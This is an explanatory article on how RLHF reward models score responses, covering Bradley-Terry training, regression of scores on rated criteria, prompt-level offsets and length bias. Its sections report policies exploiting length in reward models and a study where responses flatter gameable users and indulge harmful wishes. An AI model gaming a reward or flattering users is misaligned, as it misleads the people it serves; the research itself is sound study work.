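# What reward models respond to beyond helpfulness, harmlessness and other named criteria

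## How a reward model learns a score from comparisons

A reward model gives a language model's response to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers use this score in training as a stand-in for qualities they can name, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores also respond to properties that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the example of metaphors about creatures. Developers cannot tell from the number alone which properties those are.

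The score is used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on sample answers so that it follows instructions, and finally adjust it so that people like its answers better. The model being adjusted in this last step is called the policy. A program can check the policy's answer to an arithmetic problem, but not its short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example that opens Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a course session on preferences. But a reader who could not write a good poem can often say which of two is better, and RLHF relies on that ability.

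### From pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says something about light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the first. Companies collect these judgments in different ways. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, while ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side. But Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the judgment to chosen and rejected before training.

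The reward model usually starts out as a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction, in which developers replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has one output. The network processes the prompt and response together and produces a long list of numbers, its internal representation at the last token (word fragment) of the text. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. The score can therefore depend on anything the network represents about the response at that point, including its length and tone as well as its accuracy.

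To learn the weights, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number at all, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

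where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose that partway through training the Rayleigh answer scores 1.2 and the vague one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that an annotator picks the Rayleigh answer is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Once the gap reaches 3, the probability is 0.95, the loss is 0.05, and the pair hardly affects the weights any more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences,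 with a very large network supplying the inputs.

Because the rule gives each response a single score, it assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Human preferences do not always fit this pattern, and according to Lambert they also drift during labelling and depend on how the interface frames the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeler may also mistakenly prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or a wrong answer because it sounds confident. The loss treats these choices like any others, so training rewards the model for reproducing them.

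### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores within one prompt matters, so the top response is kept whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this would push the policy toward whatever text scores highest, however odd, so developers subtract a KL penalty. This penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Under the best attainable policy, the probability of a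 response is exactly proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula throughout its analysis.

If the starting model writes only the two sky answers, each equally often, the optimal policy gives the Rayleigh answer 69 percent of the time when β is 1, and all but about once in three thousand attempts when β is 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies, because the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. This is one reason a spurious feature (a property that moves the score without making the response better) can do damage even when it never reverses a ranking on the test set.

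Developers also use scores to filter training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies filtering that pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent. This ranks a response about the sky against one about French cooking, although the Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt.

### Where the named criteria come in

Developers tell annotators what to look for. OpenAI released its full instructions for labelling the data behind InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and they include pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Most labs keep such documents private, so outsiders rarely know what a given reward model was supposed to measure. Even with the instructions, they would not know how an annotator weighed one criterion against another. An annotator who rejects a helpful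 answer because it contains a small error produces the same label as one who rejects it because it is curt.

Separate rating scales recover some of what the label loses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, started from the complaint that existing preference datasets do not specify what makes one response more helpful than another. Their annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five scales:

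- overall helpfulness;
- correctness, the inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors;
- coherence, the consistency and clarity of expression;
- complexity, the intellectual depth of the content, from what anyone could write to what takes an expert;
- verbosity, the amount of detail.

The scales are less distinct and less reliable than their definitions suggest. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each of the 21,362 responses in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*. After heavy filtering, agreement between raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and for correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlated at 0.94, so for these annotators the two scales measured nearly the same thing.

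A reward model can also learn to predict ratings instead of the winner of a comparison. The HelpSteer2 model does this with five outputs, or heads, one for each rating scale. Other multi-head models combine their heads into one score with a weighted sum. Single-output and multi-head designs are both widely used. Of the six main reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, three, including Skywork-Reward-V2, learned from pairwise preferences through a single output, and three, including ArmoRM, learned from ratings through several. Zhang and colleagues observe that the multi-head design is expensive because people have to rate every response on every scale. The individual heads also remain opaque, because even a head labelled "helpfulness" is a learned score, and what it responds to is unknown.

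Most preference training relies on a label that records which response won but not why. For Llama 2, Meta also used the strength of each preference, adding a margin to the loss so that strong preferences would produce larger gaps between scores. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* pairs each preference with a human-written justification, but the Bradley-Terry loss can't use that text because it takes in only the two scores and which response won.

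Without looking inside a reward model, a researcher can compute the best prediction of its score from ratings on a set of named criteria, then subtract that prediction from the score. The remainder is the residual reward. Its size depends on which criteria were chosen, so a figure for it means little without the list of criteria.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to both scores in the sky example gives the Rayleigh answer 6.2 and the vague one 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the predicted probability and the loss don't change. More generally, if r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the comparisons equally well for any function c of the prompt alone. Both versions also give the same best-of-N winners, the same rate of agreement with annotators about pairs, and the same optimal policy under a KL penalty.

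The shift does change the result of filtering across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has responses scoring 2.0 and 1.0, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four. With the original scores, the developer keeps the 2.0 response and the Rayleigh answer. After the shift, the developer keeps both sky answers, including the one with "and stuff", and discards the 2.0 response.

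The prompt-level offset in a trained reward model's scores can carry information about quality, even though the loss does not guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed this offset from the scores of HelpSteer responses by subtracting the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. The rankings within each prompt did not change, but the mean helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose pairwise training did not directly constrain the offset. This is a reason to separate within-prompt variance (the variation among responses to one prompt) from between-prompt variance (the variation in average score across prompts) when analysing scores, since comparisons supervise only within-prompt variance.

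The gap is more serious when two features of the winning responses always occur together. In the invented dataset of four pairs below, the correct answer is always three words longer than the incorrect one.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | The capital of Australia is Canberra. (6 words) | It is Sydney. (3) |
| What is seven times eight? | Seven times eight is 56. (5) | It's 54. (2) |
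| At what Celsius temperature does water boil at sea level? | Water boils there at 100 degrees. (6) | At 90 degrees. (3) |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | William Shakespeare wrote the play Hamlet. (6) | Christopher Marlowe did. (3) |

Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for each word. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers is then *a* + 3*b* in all four rows. A model that rewards only correctness (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) and one that rewards only length (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) both produce a gap of 3, a predicted probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05 on every pair. So does any other combination where *a* + 3*b* = 3. The two models differ when the prompt asks for the capital of France and the answers are "Paris." and "The capital of France is Lyon." The first model gives "Paris." a 95 percent chance of being preferred, and the second gives it less than 1 percent.

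A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not help. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Training still ends with particular weights, and in the toy case we can work them out. Starting from a = b = 0, ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs within the pairs, which is 1 for correctness and 3 for words. By the time the gap reaches 3, a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, and the model gives Paris a chance of about 1.5 percent. If length is measured in hundreds of words instead, the same procedure puts nearly all the weight on correctness. Both results depend on how strongly each feature shows up in the numbers that reach the final layer, not on the annotators' reasons. In a real reward model, those numbers come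 from the language model underneath.

Length and correctness are seldom as closely linked in real datasets as in the table's eight answers, and some pairs usually break the link. Such pairs are still needed when each quality is rated separately. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity explicitly can distinguish it from overall quality, whereas one trained only on comparisons may mistake length for quality. This holds for HelpSteer2, where verbosity and helpfulness ratings correlate at only 0.06. It would fail on the eight answers in the table, because a head trained to predict correctness could do so perfectly by counting words.

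## How much of the score named criteria explain

A regression can measure how much of a reward model's score follows from ratings on named criteria. Let r be the score of a response and c₁ to c_K its ratings on K criteria, all as deviations from their averages over some dataset. The regression writes the score as

r = g₁c₁ + g₂c₂ + … + g_K c_K + e,

where each g is a fixed weight and e is the residual reward. Least squares chooses the weights that make the average of e² as small as possible. The solution is

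g = (E[ccᵀ])⁻¹ E[cr],

where c is the list of ratings and E takes an average over the dataset. E[cr] holds the covariance of each criterion with the score, and the inverse of E[ccᵀ] corrects for overlap among the criteria. With these weights, e has zero correlation with every criterion on the data used. The share of the score's variance that the criteria explain is

R² = 1 − Var(e) / Var(r).

Lamparth and colleagues use the same decomposition to define how strongly a reward model relies on a feature. They point out that the weights depend on the reward model, the features and the dataset. Training a policy against the score changes the responses, and therefore the weights.

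The weights are also less stable than R² when criteria overlap. Suppose the score correlates at 0.60 with helpfulness ratings and at 0.58 with correctness ratings, and the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.94, as they do in HelpSteer2. With all three variables standardized, the weights are 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.14 for correctness, and R² is 0.36. If a slightly different sample swapped the 0.60 and 0.58, the weights would swap too, but R² would still be 0.36. R² is therefore a usable estimate of how much the two criteria explain together, but the weights are a poor guide to which one is responsible.

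### Variation within and between prompts

The total variance of the scores is the sum of the within-prompt and between-prompt variance:

Var(r) = E[Var(r | x)] + Var(E[r | x]),

where x is the prompt. Take the sky answers, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, and a second prompt whose responses scored 2.0 and 1.0. The within-prompt variance is 0.205 and the between-prompt variance is 0.12, so 37 percent of the variance lies between prompts. Adding 5 to both sky scores leaves the within-prompt variance alone and raises the between-prompt share to 96 percent. An R² over all responses at once therefore mixes variation that the comparisons supervise with variation that they leave free. The weights g can change under such a shift too, and Lamparth and colleagues give a corrected version that does not.

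### What five ratings explain

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured both levels for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the five HelpSteer scales as the criteria, subtracted the part of each score that the ratings predicted, and recorded how much variance this removed. The responses came from the validation sets of HelpSteer2 (519 prompts with two responses each) and the original HelpSteer (378 prompts with four responses each).

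| Dataset | Share of within-prompt variance explained | Share of between-prompt variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.31 to 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| HelpSteer | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.46 |

On HelpSteer2, the five ratings leave between 58 and 69 percent of the within-prompt variance in the models' scores unexplained. Three of the six models have separate heads for rated attributes, and the researchers scored those models on the helpfulness head alone. The five ratings explain less than half of the variance even in that head's scores, though it was trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

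The spread among models seems to follow their training data. On HelpSteer, the ratings explain the most for ArmoRM (0.46) and the Mistral-based DPA (0.43), which both trained on HelpSteer ratings. They explain less for Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.27), which learned from pairwise preferences, and its uncertainty interval does not overlap with ArmoRM's. On HelpSteer2, URM, another attribute model, has the highest figure, and its training included HelpSteer2. Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.39) is ahead of ArmoRM (0.35) and DPA (0.31) there, but all the intervals overlap, so this order could be due to chance. A model may therefore have a high R² only because it trained on similar ratings, and its scores on other data could depend more on other things.

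Sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) combined with simple text features explain the scores no better than the ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted four kinds of predictor to these inputs, including boosted trees and a small neural network. On prompts not used to fit them, the predictors explained 7% to 35% of the total variance in scores.

### The part that belongs to the prompt

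Reward models' scores depend on the prompt far more than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six models' scores. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, the estimate is −1 percent, effectively zero. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero because the estimator subtracts the differences among prompt averages that chance would produce.) On the original HelpSteer, the share is 45 to 65 percent for eighteen scorers, including some general language models acting as judges, and 26 percent for the human raters.

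Noise in the ratings could account for some of the gap on HelpSteer, because random error within prompts lowers the human share. Correcting for this error gives a human share between 32 and 55 percent, depending on how reliable the ratings are. The same correction barely changes the human share on HelpSteer2, which is already near zero. But the two datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating procedure, and HelpSteer2 raters scored the two responses to a prompt in sequence. They may have rated each response partly against the other, which would remove prompt-level differences from their ratings regardless of the responses' true quality.

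As a check on whether prompt difficulty matters, adjusting the scores for complexity and verbosity ratings changes the share of each model's score variance that lies between prompts by at most 0.02. Complexity is the only HelpSteer2 scale on which human ratings vary mostly between prompts, with a share of 0.64. Adjusting for all five ratings raises the models' shares on HelpSteer2 by 0.01 to 0.10, because the ratings remove proportionally more of the variance within prompts than between them.

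Some of this prompt-level variation carries information about quality, which is why all six models selected less helpful HelpSteer responses without it. Removing it replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses. The new responses had mean ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then tested this by fine-tuning three versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer ratings. One version learned each prompt's true average rating and the differences among its responses, another learned averages that the researchers had shuffled among prompts, and the third learned only the differences.

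| Training target for the prompt average | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt | Mean helpfulness of the top 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.753 | 3.35 |
| Shuffled average | 0.747 | 3.23 |
| None | 0.761 | 3.23 |

The version with no target for the average ranked pairs best, but it selected worse responses than the version that learned the true averages. The gain has not yet carried over to a trained policy. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model on data filtered with or without the prompt-level part, the resulting policies won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the starting model in both cases.

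### Scoring a response without its prompt

Another way to divide the score is to separate the part that depends on the response alone from the part that depends on its match with the prompt. The first part, the prompt-free reward, is the average score the response would get across prompts it was not written for. The rest is the prompt-related reward. A confident, well-organised essay might have a high prompt-free reward even if it was given in answer to a request for a pancake recipe.

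Modrzejewski and Radzikowski approximated this split by rescoring each HelpSteer2 response under four random wrong prompts. Scores fell by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations for five of the six models and by 1.1 for the sixth, Tulu-3. Between 88 and 99 percent of responses scored higher with the correct prompt than with any of the wrong ones. In a combined fit, the match between a response and its prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. They cite Mao and colleagues' 2025 information-theoretic reward decomposition as one of the earlier tests that use such gaps in reward.

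A large matching term shows that the models detect irrelevant answers, which is an easy task. A more informative test is to replace every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and see how the ranking of relevant answers changes. On HelpSteer, a response rated one standard deviation more helpful than the others for its prompt normally scores 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. Under the fixed instruction, the difference ranges from +0.21 for DPA to −0.19 for URM. It is negative for URM and one of the Skywork models, so the part of their scores that doesn't depend on the prompt tends to favour the less helpful response. On HelpSteer2, the differences under the fixed instruction are positive but small, at 0.07 to 0.23.

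Most of the clustering by prompt remains after this replacement, presumably because responses to one prompt share a topic and a style, but it carries little information about human ratings. On HelpSteer, a model's average score for a prompt normally correlates with the average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. Under the fixed instruction, the highest correlation for any model is 0.15 and the lowest is −0.03. The fixed instruction is an odd input for a reward model, so these figures may overstate the loss.

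One proposed remedy is to train the reward model to reduce the part of the score that does not depend on the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) assumes that a response has two hidden causes, the intention in the prompt and artifacts unrelated to the context. It adds a regularisation term to training so that the reward favours responses that fit the intention. However, a general preference for polite or well-organised answers does not depend on the prompt either, and developers may want to keep it.

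### A harm score with text features added

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports a similar regression on a different kind of reward. The reward came from a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than a network trained on preference pairs. The model played a user and predicted how satisfied that user would be with a response. The regression covered only "gameable" users, who want encouragement for something harmful or agreement with their politics. A second language model rated how far each response went along with what the user wanted.

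The regression used 15,636 responses from eleven policies in three settings. In one, a chatbot gives therapy-style advice to people with ongoing problems. In another, a general assistant advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to lose weight. The third consists of political questions. The researchers first predicted the reward from the harm rating alone, then added counts and measures taken from the text.

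| Setting | R², harm rating alone | R², text features added |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Action advice | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Political questions | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The text features account for about a quarter of what the harm rating left unexplained in action advice, a fifth in therapy talk and an eighth in political questions. Refusals and cautious phrases such as "important to" and "before making" lowered the reward in all three settings. Asking the user questions raised the reward in both advice settings. In political questions, words like "however" raised it, although the researchers had expected such signs of balance to annoy a partisan user. They noticed that many responses stated the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right.

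The reward could still depend strongly on harm in therapy talk, despite the low figure, because policies in that setting produced few harmful responses and a criterion that barely varies cannot explain much variance. The gains from the text features are probably somewhat overstated, because Eshuijs and colleagues chose the features to fit this residual, after reading the responses whose reward departed most from the harm rating. Applying the same list to new policies would be a fairer test.

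### What the remainder can hold

A large residual has at least five possible causes, so it does not show that a reward model has learned something bad. The causes call for different responses from a developer.

Noise in the ratings lowers R². Suppose that a rating equals the true quality plus an unrelated error. The rating's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true quality. The error increases the rating's variance but leaves its covariance with the score unchanged, so R² with the rating equals R² with the true quality multiplied by the reliability. Dividing by the reliability corrects for this. With an R² of 0.36 and a reliability of 0.7, the corrected figure is 0.36 / 0.7, or about 0.51.

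The correction is exact only for a single criterion. If two scales measured the same quality with independent errors, using both would average out some of the error, raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82 and making the corrected figure 0.44. The five HelpSteer scales also differ in reliability. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared one HelpSteer2 annotator with the others, they obtained 0.62 for helpfulness but 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. The average of three raters' helpfulness scores has a reliability of about 0.73, and dividing the within-prompt figures for HelpSteer2 by this gives 0.42 to 0.58. These rough estimates suggest that noise in the ratings accounts for a sizeable part of the residual, but far from all of it. Instability in the scores themselves adds little, since rewording the prompt accounts for only 1 to 5 percent of their variance.

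A linear regression can understate how much of the score a named criterion explains if the score depends on that criterion non-linearly. For example, a reward model might give a response with verbosity v a score of −(v − 2)², so that medium verbosity scores highest. Responses with verbosity 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would then score −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4. The best straight line through these points is flat, so R² is zero, although verbosity determines the score completely. Thresholds and interactions cause the same problem, for example when a model rewards detail only in correct answers. Adding squares and products of the ratings to the regression would reveal most such cases.

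Prompt-level offsets increase the residual without affecting any comparison between responses to the same prompt. Researchers can remove them before the regression by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings. This suits questions about best-of-N sampling or KL-penalised training, but not questions about filtering across prompts.

People may prefer a response for a good reason that none of the named criteria cover, such as its humour or tact, and different people may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, which instruction they followed and what errors they are prone to.

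Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Suppose 80 percent of users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and value the omission at 1 point. The other 20 percent need the information and value it at 10 points. Including it is better on average (2.0 points against 0.8), but four comparisons in five favour leaving it out, so Bradley-Terry training scores the answer without it about 1.4 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. A regression of the reward model's scores on helpfulness ratings would leave part of this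 effect in the residual, because the strength of the minority's need affects a helpfulness rating but not the count of wins.

To detect hidden context, they trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response, with a mean and a variance. The share of total variance due to differences among the means is another kind of r². It measures how consistently annotators' choices follow from the response, so it is not comparable with the share of a score that ratings explain. They applied the method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. This r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 on both together. A second version of the method gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) but the same pattern. The absolute values evidently depend on the method, so the drop when the two kinds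 of pairs are mixed is more informative.

The mixture also affected behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave ordinary reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. A model trained on the helpfulness pairs preferred the harmful response 52 percent of the time, one trained on the harmlessness pairs 4 percent, and one trained on both 25 percent. Helpfulness and harmlessness are both named criteria, but the combined model had no record of which one each annotator had applied.

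Spurious features such as length or flattery, including ones nobody thought to name in advance, may show up in the residual, but its size doesn't show or limit how much they matter. This is because least squares attributes to a named criterion the effect of anything that varies along with it. In the invented dataset of four questions, where the correct answer was always three words longer, a model that rewards only length has a within-prompt R² of 1 on correctness and a residual of zero. The same model still prefers an answer that names the wrong capital of France if that answer is longer.

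### Whether labelled heads measure what their labels say

The regression is still necessary for a multi-head reward model, because a head's output can depend on more than the criterion it is named after. ArmoRM has 19 heads with names such as helpfulness and verbosity. A separate small network uses the prompt to set a weight for each head, and the final score is the weighted sum. Every point of the score therefore belongs to a named head, but the five ratings explain only 0.35 of the within-prompt variance of the helpfulness head on HelpSteer2.

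An informal audit of the 19 heads shows how much the test data affects whether a head's label seems accurate. The audit first measured how often each head scored the annotators' chosen response higher in 800 HH-RLHF pairs, and only one head reached 65 percent. It then used HelpSteer2 pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one scale and by at most one point on each of the other four.

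| Head | Agreement with annotators' choices, HH-RLHF | Agreement with raters, pairs that isolate the head's own scale |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 65% |

The HH-RLHF column is weak evidence against the labels. A verbosity head can measure verbosity accurately and still fail to predict which response people prefer. The result for helpfulness looks worse, but the audit used the first 800 pairs without recording which criterion annotators had applied. If most of them were choosing the less harmful response, a sound helpfulness head should often score the other response higher, because the less harmful response is frequently a refusal.

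The isolated pairs are a better test, though not an independent one, since ArmoRM was trained on HelpSteer ratings that use the same five scales. The verbosity head agrees well with the raters, as does the complexity head, though on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness head agrees much less, contradicting the raters on a third of the pairs, even where they saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Four other heads agreed with the raters on 71 or 72 percent of the same pairs, but with 200 pairs that lead could be chance.

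The heads also overlap heavily. The helpfulness and correctness heads correlate at 0.94 across the HH-RLHF responses, which the audit attributes to the underlying language model. A simpler explanation is that the heads learned this overlap from human ratings like those in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness scores also correlate at 0.94.

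## Length and formatting

Researchers saw as early as 2020 that language models write longer responses after RLHF, but most attributed this to the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it mainly to the reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on Stack Exchange counted as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to a conversation, under instructions that made one of them less helpful. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens in WebGPT, from 203 to 257 in Stack and from 59 to 94 in RLCD.

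The average score can rise after training because responses improve at every length, or only because more of them are long. To distinguish these causes, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into 20-token length buckets and measured how much the average score rose within each bucket. Suppose short responses always score 0, long ones always score 1, and training raises the share of long ones from 20 to 80 percent. The overall average rises by 0.6, but the average within each bucket doesn't change.

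In WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82 overall but by 0.02 among responses of similar length, so only about 2 percent of the gain was independent of length. That figure is shaky because few responses after training were as short as those before, which left little to compare. Tripling the KL penalty held WebGPT responses to 120 tokens and raised the share to 15 percent, but length still accounted for most of the gain. The share was 27 percent in RLCD and 53 percent in Stack, where the starting responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

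The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length / L − 1|, which is highest when a response is exactly the target length L. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the resulting policies with the starting model.

| Setting | Win rate, learned reward model | Win rate, length formula | Win rate, length formula without KL penalty | Win rate, longest of 8 samples |
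|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 53% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 51% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement from RLHF. The simulated annotators may favour long responses, but that can't fully explain the result, because in WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer responses than training with the length reward did and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive text.

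The preference data favour longer responses only slightly. The longer response was preferred in 56 percent of WebGPT pairs, 60 percent of Stack pairs and 63 percent of RLCD pairs. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. During training, the models showed little preference between the two responses in most pairs. When they were confident, they mostly favoured the longer response, including in most of the pairs where they were confident but wrong. Length is evidently an easy pattern to learn, and a model that has difficulty learning from the rest of the data will rely on it.

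Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often, removed the correlation with length in WebGPT and Stack. It also cut the WebGPT model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. In RLCD the correlation fell only slightly, to 0.62, so an imbalance in the labels can't be its only source.

The relation between length and reward is also nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A linear regression on word count would leave some of the effect of length in the residual.

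### Newer models and overcorrection

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The oldest, which the open-source project OpenAssistant released in 2023, builds on DeBERTa, a text-reading network. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training pipeline, but start from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The fifth is a Llama-based model from the research institute AllenAI.

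The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words by adding explanation, keeping the answers the same. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should rank the correct one above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

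| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to incorrect one | Prefers verbose correct answer to incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the two solutions are about equally long, so its 83.7 percent reflects their length, not their mathematics. The four newer models can distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, but their scores fall by 7 to 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. The AllenAI model scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one on 44 percent of the problems.

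The newer models overcorrect: in the earlier toy example each word earned *b* points, and on this test their *b* is in effect negative. The verbose solution is 293 words longer than the incorrect one, and it loses whenever the penalty for those words exceeds the points for being right. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model on different data. The long rewrites may also contain padding or new mistakes that deserve a lower score, though a sound reward model should rarely score them below a wrong answer.

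The same models penalize length only in some settings. Fein and colleagues also generated 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and measured the correlation between score and length within each prompt's responses. On general instructions from the benchmark AlpacaEval, the average correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.06 and 0.14 for the Skywork models and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. On GSM8K it was 0.30 for DeBERTa and within 0.03 of zero for the other four. A model's scores can therefore be almost uncorrelated with ordinary variation in length and still drop when a solution is deliberately padded.

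The measured correlation between length and reward also depends on how researchers pool the data. When Fein and colleagues calculated one correlation across all the AlpacaEval prompts, its average size across the five models was 0.32, compared with 0.10 within prompts. The gap may arise because prompts that call for long answers receive higher scores on average. This would not affect best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt. Removing a single length direction from the internal representations brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for most models.

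### Information and mere length

Word count is hard to classify as a spurious feature because extra words often add something the reader wants. If one response about a medicine uses 50 extra words to list the side effects and another uses 50 to repeat its opening paragraph, a regression on length treats the two additions the same.

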